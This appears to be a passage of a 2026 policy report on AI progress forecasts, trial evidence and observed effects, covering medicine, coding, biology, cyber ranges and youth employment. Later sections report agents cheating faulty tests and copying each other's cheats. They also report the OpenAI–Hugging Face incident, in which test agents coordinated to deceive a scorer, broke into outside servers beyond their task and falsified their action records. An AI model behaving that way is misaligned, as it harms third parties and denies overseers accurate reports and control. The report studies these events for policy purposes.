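In its spring 2026 survey, the institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, although METR had already published estimates of shorter doubling times. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. By the rough conversion used earlier, the 27-hour horizon METR reported in November would correspond to nearly seven hours at 80% success, about twice the forecast.

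The median expert also expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected this by 2028 and the public by 2037. But eight hours is less than 1.4 doublings from the May figure, so AI would get there in early 2027 even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months.

Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it only a 30% chance. In 2026, AI produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems, which makes the 30% estimate look far too low.

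Superforecasters also seem to expect AGI sooner than they did in 2022. In that year's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts debated existential risks for months and still disagreed substantially about AI at the end. The superforecasters gave about a 20% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In 2026, the institute's superforecasters gave answers that imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. The two questions set different tests for AGI, so the comparison is rough.

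The AI Futures Project has erred in the other direction. By its own count, AI has progressed at roughly 70–90% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. That error is fairly small for such a detailed forecast, though the team chooses which predictions to count and grades them itself. The scenario also had China consolidating its AI projects by mid-2026, which the team says has not happened as far as it knows.

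Forecasts have also moved in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters, who in 2023 and 2024 moved their dates earlier. All but one of those who changed their dates in 2025 moved them later, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. A legislature that tied a law to the latest median would have to keep rewriting it.

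### What the panel expects speed to bring

In two surveys in mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel what would happen if AI progress up to 2030 was slow or rapid. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table combines the experts' median answers from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. A catastrophe here means that AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years.

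| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

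Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because policy and society have less time to adapt. But the fivefold difference in risk between scenarios, both by 2050 and by 2100, overstates what slowing down would achieve. AI in the rapid scenario is also far more capable, so the higher figures include the danger of having such AI at all. Delaying the same capabilities by a year or two would not necessarily reduce the risk from 10% to close to 2%.

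The forecasts allow a rough comparison of the benefits and harms of rapid progress. They imply that by 2050 it would add four percentage points to the chance of an event that kills at least 800 million people, an expected loss of more than 30 million lives. If the gap in disease deaths widened steadily from 2030, rapid progress would prevent about 11 million deaths from the three diseases by 2050. Other medical advances could save many more lives, so this comparison doesn't show that rapid progress is bad on balance. Improving safety could also be valuable, since halving the 5% risk of such an event would save about 20 million lives in expectation, more than the benefit from those three diseases.

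The panel thinks smaller disasters are much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035. That implies about a 31% chance by 2035. Even so, 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

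### Economists' signatures and growth forecasts

The panel's growth forecasts are modest given that *We Must Act Now* compares AI to the Industrial Revolution. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to be growing at 5% a year in 2050, up from about 2% in recent decades. At 5%, an economy doubles in 14 years instead of 35. The experts see only a one-in-ten chance that growth will reach 10% or more. They expect emerging economies to grow at close to 6%, about the same rate as in the 2000s. Some fear that AI will stop workers there from moving into more productive jobs.

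*AI 2040*, a scenario by Kokotajlo's team, is a proposal rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, but economic growth still reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. The scenario shows how much people who all call for preparation can differ about what they are preparing for.

On average, the panel's experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be comparable to that of agriculture or greater, and the same chance that it will be on the scale of electricity. An economist with those views could sign *We Must Act Now* in good conscience while thinking an economic revolution less likely than not, because its claims are only about what could happen.

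Some economists also signed or refused for reasons that have little to do with dates, so better growth forecasts would probably not change their minds. Daron Acemoglu signed because he thinks AI companies are trying to displace people from meaningful work and should change direction, Axios reported. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution accepts that AI might have big effects and risks, but he objects that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and says that those who steered nuclear power destroyed it.

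### Who answers, and what they have at stake

People who think AI will matter a great deal are more likely to study it, and may be more willing to answer surveys about it. Sarma and colleagues warn that this selection may make researchers' forecasts of the field's progress too optimistic. Prediction markets have a similar problem, because traders with a stake in AI companies may want to move a price for publicity.

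Company leaders often forecast the earliest dates, and some expect AGI within one to four years. They see unreleased models, so they may know something the panel does not. They also need to raise money, and investors pay more for a company that is close to a breakthrough. Outsiders cannot tell from a forecast alone whether inside knowledge or the need for funding influenced it more. Campaigners for a slowdown have opposing policy interests, but they also benefit from early dates, which make their proposals more urgent.

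Surveys about governance also depend on who answers them. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) invited 203 specialists in AI policy to a study in mid-2024, and 29 took part over two rounds. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry. Participants broadly agreed that whether European AI rules last will depend more on enforcement than on their scope or technical details. They also tended to rate the policies they most wanted, such as more citizen participation, as less likely to happen. Several stressed the need for international governance, given growing rivalry between states.

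The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of the US–China agreement they advocate, or something like it, at 5–20%. These are different groups answering different questions, but together their forecasts suggest that governments are more likely to act alone than to cooperate in the way advocates most want.

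### Acting before anyone agrees on a date

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for a range of possible futures instead of a single date, and to time their responses according to the domain. In their view, governments should time safety and security measures to what AI can do, because a dangerous capability can matter before many people use it. Governments can wait for observed changes in jobs and productivity before acting on workforce policy, and should continue investing in innovation regardless of the forecasts.

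They also recommend triggers that would make governments reconsider their plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks. That trigger may be close, since two working weeks is 80 hours, about 1.6 doublings from the 27-hour horizon of November 2026. Models would reach 80 hours, at 50% success, around May 2027 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or in the autumn of 2027 if it doubles every seven. Because the trigger might be met in six months, it is useful only if governments decide beforehand how to respond.

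People with very different forecasts can still agree to start preparing now. If a rule takes two years to start protecting people, adopting it in December 2027 instead of December 2026 leaves them unprotected in 2029. Someone whose median forecast is 2028 might see a 15% chance that the danger strikes in 2029, and someone whose median is 2045 might see a 3% chance. If being ready is worth 50 times what preparation costs, starting now makes sense for anyone who puts the chance above 2%, which includes both of them. A pause worth only three times its cost would need a chance above 33%, so neither would support it on these grounds.

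A weakness of this reasoning is that a large enough assumed benefit can justify preparing for almost anything. The factor of 50 therefore needs as much scrutiny as the dates, and it depends on whether the preparation would work. Very short timelines also weaken the case for building institutions slowly. If AI takes over research in 2027, a rule that takes effect at the end of 2028 will be too late to govern that change. People who expect this have more reason to favour measures that need almost no lead time. *How to pace the US frontier* lists a pause as its first option, and the AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose one with little preparation.

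## Experiments and controlled tests of benefits and harms

The expert panel relied mostly on judgment to forecast the effects of fast AI progress. Controlled tests instead compare what people achieve with and without AI, or what a new model and an older one achieve under the same conditions. This makes the results more trustworthy for the setting the researchers chose, but they may be quite different in other settings or with next year's models.

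### Diagnosis and screening

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the possible diagnoses. The company announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The system correctly diagnosed 83% of the hardest cases, 304 that had appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. Doctors who could use textbooks and search the internet got 36% right, and doctors without those aids got 22%. On more typical cases, from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

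The size of the gap depends heavily on what help the doctors may use. In an earlier version of the study, described in The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* (2025), 21 doctors with no search engines, textbooks or colleagues to consult scored 19.9%, against the system's 85%. In the new study, reference materials alone cut the system's lead from 61 percentage points to 47. Specialists might have cut it further, but the study compared the system only with generalists. Specialists or teams usually handle such difficult cases, as IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out. The emergency cases, where the gap is smaller, are therefore the better guide to ordinary care.

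IT之家 also reports that much of the system's improvement came from better underlying models, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best. If that is right, slowing frontier model development in general would delay this kind of benefit.

The simulated cases probably favour the AI system because they come from a medical journal, where every patient is ill and every case has a known answer. A clinic also sees many people with nothing seriously wrong, and a system that excels at rare diseases could still harm them through false alarms and needless tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

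People may also fail to benefit from a model's knowledge, so testing the model alone can badly overestimate how much it will help them. In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and where to seek help. The language models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. Those models are now old, and newer ones may be better at getting users to supply details they have left out.

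The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden is stronger evidence of benefit because the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 real patients to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each image for risk, and a single radiologist read most of the low-risk ones. Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, found that AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group. It needed 44% fewer readings and did not significantly increase false alarms.

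Earlier detection helps only if it prevents later harm, so the researchers followed the women for two years. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet*, reported 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. This is enough to conclude that AI-supported screening was no worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group had about 76 more cancers detected at screening and only about 11 fewer in the following two years. Some of the extra tumours might therefore have been found at a later screening, or never have caused harm.

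Enrolment in the MASAI trial began in April 2021, and the two-year results appeared in January 2026. If the length of software tasks that frontier models could complete doubled every seven months, it would have grown more than 200-fold in that time. Requiring a trial like MASAI for every frontier model would therefore produce results long after the model was obsolete. But MASAI tested a specialised image reader, so a limit on frontier models would not have stopped the trial.

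### Programmers with and without AI

Most randomised studies of programmers have found that AI helps, but the size of the benefit varies widely. The largest, by Cui and colleagues, covered 4,867 developers at three companies, some of whom received an AI tool that suggests code as they type. Developers with the tool completed about 26% more tasks (95% confidence interval roughly 6% to 46%), and less experienced developers gained more.

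METR's trial in early 2025 produced the best-known result in the other direction. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. With AI they took 19% longer. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster. This is a good reason to distrust employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, including the informal estimates from Anthropic.

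METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and no longer found a slowdown, according to results it described in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less. Neither result is distinguishable from zero, as the intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second. The 4% saving matches the 1.04-fold speed-up that Kokotajlo treats as a rough lower bound.

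METR also found that its method was becoming unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were withholding some tasks from the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. If those were the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial underestimated the benefit. Fast adoption can therefore leave researchers without the comparison group they need to measure a technology's effects. Governments that want such evidence have to collect it early, while enough people are still willing to work without the technology.

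Using AI can also reduce how much programmers learn. In an experiment at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to use an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. The assisted group finished slightly sooner, but the difference could be due to chance. They averaged 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others. The experiment was small and covered a single short session. If the effect lasts, companies may end up with fewer people able to check the code AI writes.

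### Breaking into a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models, tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks, called *cyber ranges*, without human help. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, poorly defended company. An attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that human professionals would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range in April 2026. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks*, while the next-best model averaged 16.

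AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its designers followed many standard defensive practices and did not deliberately include a way in, so a model had to find one. They expected the range to remain difficult for some time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it. The times and costs in the table come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

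| Model | Range | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both Astra models did what AISI calls original security research. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

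The test conditions limit what the results show about real companies. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make OpenAI's models refuse to help with hacking, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in. A set-up error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no passwords, but in effect they started with a foothold that a real attacker would first have to gain.

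The error matters less for the comparison between models, because GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had the same head start and still failed every time, although AISI thinks more time or different instructions might have helped it. That model came out in July, so the improvement took a few months. No human team attacked Zero Energy, so the test doesn't show whether the models are better than skilled human attackers.

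Twelve successes in twelve runs mean, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed on this network at least 78% of the time. But all twelve attacks were on the same network, so the proportion of other networks that it could break into might be much lower. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the agency's warning against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The NCSC does consider it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that lack basic protections. It also expects that defenders could detect such attacks if they are looking for them.

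Testing GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards exaggerates what an ordinary customer can do with it today. But it is the right test of what someone could do with a stolen copy, or with an equally capable model whose weights are published, since users can remove the safeguards from such a model.

Tests on real products partly address the gap between simulations and real-world conditions. Irregular, a security company, asks models to find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult class. Both models did better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels are rough or the samples small. Still, the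 model that beat Zero Energy in every completed run failed most of the medium and hard challenges on real products.

Zero Energy took five months to build. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 2.6-fold in five months, so a test designed for today's models will often be too easy by the time it is ready. A law that requires testing before release therefore has to fund a steady supply of new tests.

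### Novices in the biology laboratory

Officials and researchers worry that AI could help untrained people misuse biology. Two randomised studies from early 2026 had different results, largely because one tested knowledge and the other tested practical skill.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology tasks done at a computer. Those with access to language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). The novices with models also did better than experts on most of the tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the models' full benefit.

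*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory over eight weeks. The participants attempted a series of standard tasks that together require skills relevant to misuse. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% in the group with only the internet. These percentages represent about four and five people, so the trial could have detected only a very large difference in completion.

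The AI group did somewhat better on most of the tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a moderate hindrance, no effect and a substantial gain. If AI did raise the chance of success 1.4-fold at each of five independent steps, it would raise the chance of completing all five about 5.4-fold.

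The laboratory trial is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, because hands-on skill was a real barrier that good written advice did not remove. The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of December 2026, which can work far longer without help and may be better at identifying a beginner's mistakes. Anyone who dismisses METR's 2025 slowdown finding as out of date should treat this result the same way. Repeating the trial with current models would cost little relative to what is at stake in the decisions that depend on it.

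Novices are only one group of potential misusers. People with laboratory training are more likely to lack knowledge than manual skill, and the computer-based study suggests that AI is good at supplying knowledge. Neither study measured how much AI helps trained people, or how much it helps those who develop vaccines and treatments.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Some harms can occur even when no user has bad intentions. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 experiments on whether AI agents pick up cheating from one another. The experiments followed plans fixed in advance and used six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. In the basic set-up, an agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty automatic test. Honest agents either reported the fault or submitted correct code that this test would reject. Agents cheated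 if they tailored their code to pass the faulty test, against the instructions.

Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 that shared a file of their teammates' submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated. The file was still empty, so they could not have been copying. Vaid traced the increase to the team instructions, which included a sentence telling agents that their code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases (44%).

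Agents copied cheating when they saw it. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat did little to prevent this, and the agents went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The experiment is artificial, since every problem contained a temptation to cheat and the cheating harmed nobody. Real teams of agents may meet faulty tests only occasionally, and people or other software may catch the results. But the finding matters for testing rules, because an evaluator who tested one agent at a time, under the first set of instructions, would have measured 7% and missed most of the problem. Companies increasingly run agents in large teams, so evaluators should test them in teams and vary the instructions. A testing law could require this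 at fairly little expense. Making the agents honest would still be a research problem, and Amodei's argument that safety work needs more time is more convincing for that problem.

### One skill for repair and attack

A person or a model uses the same skill to find a software flaw whether the aim is to repair it or to exploit it. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, credited AI in November 2026 with helping people to find and fix flaws faster than ever. Horne said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. At that point experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks.

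Attackers and defenders may not benefit equally from AI. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers can use it more freely than defenders (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker needs only one method that works and loses little if an AI agent breaks something, while a hospital that lets an agent alter its systems could lose a day's appointments if the agent makes a mistake.

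Who benefits depends mostly on who gets a capable model first and how fast repairs spread. Suppose that a new model makes it possible to find a particular flaw, and that each side finds it at a steady average rate of λ a month once it has the model. Defenders get the model L months before attackers, and a company needs P months to receive and install a repair after a defender finds the flaw. The chance that attackers find the flaw while the company is still exposed is

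½e^(−λ(L − P)) if P is at most L, and 1 − ½e^(−λ(P − L)) if P is longer.

In the table, the search takes two months on average (λ = 0.5), except in the last column, where a better model cuts it to one month for both sides.

| Time to install the repair | No head start | Four-month head start | Four-month head start, better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 11% | 2% |
| 3 months | 89% | 30% | 18% |
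| 6 months | 98% | 82% | 93% |

The better model makes a company safer if the company can install patches within the defenders' head start, and less safe otherwise. So faster AI progress can help well-run organisations while hurting those with neglected systems. The example understates the risk to slow companies, because attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, and AI speeds this up. This is one reason to follow the NCSC's advice to install patches within hours instead of days.

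Defenders get a head start because developers can give them the most capable models first, as OpenAI does by reserving the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra for approved security users. The head start ends when a comparable open-weight model appears. KBY Technologies reports that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, and that the NCSC expects them to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. AISI's 2025 evaluations found a lag of six to ten months. AISI cautions against using the more recent figure to predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in ability. If they do so quickly, defenders will have even less time.

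For software flaws, these numbers support targeted rules over a general slowdown. With a four-month head start, cutting the repair time from six months to one lowers the chance of exposure from 82% to 11%. Slowing AI progress enough to avoid the better model lowers that chance only from 93% to 82% for the company that takes six months, and raises it from 2% to 11% for the company that takes one. Governments could require suppliers to fix flaws promptly, pay to replace systems that nobody can update, and make developers offer strong models to defenders before general release.

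A slowdown could even backfire if only the leading companies took part. If they lost three months while developers of open models kept their pace, the open models' lag of four to six months would shrink to one to three. But those developers learn from the leaders, as in Gan's model of two countries, so they would probably slow down somewhat too. A slowdown that covered everyone would preserve the lag and give organisations more time to deal with old flaws before the next model arrived.

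Recent attacks suggest that slow repair of known weaknesses is already a bigger problem than the discovery of new ones. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC reported on 24 November that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September, and none of them exploited a new weakness. Zero Energy shows that models can find a new route into a network, but so far criminals seem to be succeeding with old ones.

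The case for targeted rules is weaker where repair is slow or impossible. Nobody can update the human body within hours of discovering a weakness, and making and distributing a vaccine usually takes far longer than the few months by which open models trail the frontier. Giving defenders a head start therefore achieves much less, and governments have more reason to keep dangerous abilities out of widely available models. If the safeguards work and the weights stay secret, they could do that by withholding particular knowledge or screening users, without slowing the models that read mammograms or write code.

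Giving trusted people first access does not help against a model that misbehaves on its own, because the trusted users would be the first to run it. Developers can delay the more capable model until researchers can prevent such behaviour, or deploy it only where its mistakes do little damage. Vaid's experiments show that the problem exists in small, harmless tasks, but not how much worse it becomes as models improve. A government would need to know this before choosing the delay.

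## Observed effects of AI in use

Records of AI in use show what happened once scientists, employers and criminals had it, whereas controlled tests show what it can do under conditions that researchers choose. However, the records seldom show what would have happened without AI.

### What scientists and firms have gained

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Nearly half used it every day. The time saved is the scientists' own estimate, and programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Most of the research team work for Google, which sells AI.

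The survey is weaker evidence that discoveries are arriving a sixth faster. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. They also reported spending substantial time checking AI's output. Codreanu told Gamble (2026) in an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that discovery still depends on tasks that AI may not yet do well. If a project takes four months at a desk and six in a laboratory, using AI to halve the desk work would cut the total from ten months to eight, and a scientist could finish 25% more projects a year. Even if AI did the desk work instantly, the gain could not exceed 67%.

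Usage logs don't rely on people's memory of how they used AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, which is consistent with AI helping with desk work. Scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests. The logs can't show whether any discovery came sooner, and the scientists had enrolled in a special ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they are probably keener on AI than most.

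The Banque de France's *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises* reports that by early 2026 more than two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI. Most relied on general-purpose tools for work such as administration and sales. The firms reported limited economic effects so far, mainly productivity gains. They expect larger gains and a moderate fall in employment over the next three years.

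Gains of this size would be hard to see in national productivity figures. If 40% of workers used AI and each saved 5% of their working time, output per hour would rise by about 2%. Spread over four years, that is half a percentage point a year, which is easy to miss amid the normal variation in productivity growth. The absence of a visible boom is therefore only weak evidence that AI isn't helping, though it counts against claims that AI has already transformed the economy.

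### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest signs of harm to workers are among people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most susceptible groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most susceptible groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 is about 0.81).

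The 19% is a gap between two groups, not the share of jobs that either group lost to AI. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a warehouse job lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other, so that person adds to the gap twice. Employment fell by only about 2% among all 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample and rose by about 6% among workers of all ages.

Attributing the whole gap to AI also assumes that the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Several findings make AI a plausible cause. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and the declines are concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for the education an occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT,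 and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll records do. Brynjolfsson also helped to organise *We Must Act Now*, but he and his colleagues call their results descriptive and say they do not estimate AI's causal effect.

French data show a similar pattern in hiring. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that since late 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations than elsewhere. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent hires a year. But fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment at firms that use AI heavily does not differ significantly from that at other firms. Employers need fewer replacements when fewer people leave, so hiring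 can fall without a matching fall in the number of jobs, though this still leaves fewer openings for young people without a job.

The French study compares firms that use AI heavily with other firms, so it measures AI use more directly than a ranking of occupations can. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and if growing firms adopt it sooner, their growth could hide jobs that AI replaced. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs, and says that jobs better suited to remote work are easier to automate. Employers can also move such jobs abroad, which would look much the same in hiring data. In the American study, the gap remained after the researchers accounted for remote work.

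Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that the job market was weak for young people across occupations. AI may still account for a small part of the decline, and similar weakness could explain part of the falls in France and the United States.

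The American gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, much more slowly than AI's capabilities grew. In those eleven months, the length of software tasks that the best models could complete grew roughly eightfold if it doubled every 3.6 months, or sixfold if it doubled every 4.2 months. If AI is causing the gap, governments can therefore watch the harm develop and respond with training or income support, as long as they keep collecting the data.

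### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Another harm occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody outside OpenAI had adopted the model involved.

OpenAI had given the agents a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a short piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Most of the activity came from an experimental model OpenAI never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and some tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026),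 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198 unsolved tasks.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation at OpenAI's offices by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours the agents had a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flags, so hundreds of them divided up the work of deceiving it. Some ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks but gave the others useful information. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators think they did so mainly to learn how the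 scoring program worked.

OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents could have passed with the flags they already had, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Agents often recognised in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One stopped because the action was unauthorised, then continued when another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. This is worrying because people rely on these records to find out what agents have done.

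According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets the company hosts. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such assurances cover only the records someone has examined. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI says they did not affect customer data.

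| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, and they decide the test can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the affected service offline after an outage; tests resume two days later |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by AI agents of unknown origin |
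| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, connects it to Hugging Face and discloses its role |

OpenAI had its first warning more than six weeks before the break-in, and the victim announced the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Afterwards, OpenAI isolated the experimental model's weights, paused part of the training of models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires automated monitoring of agents' reasoning when it trains or tests its stronger models with software tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

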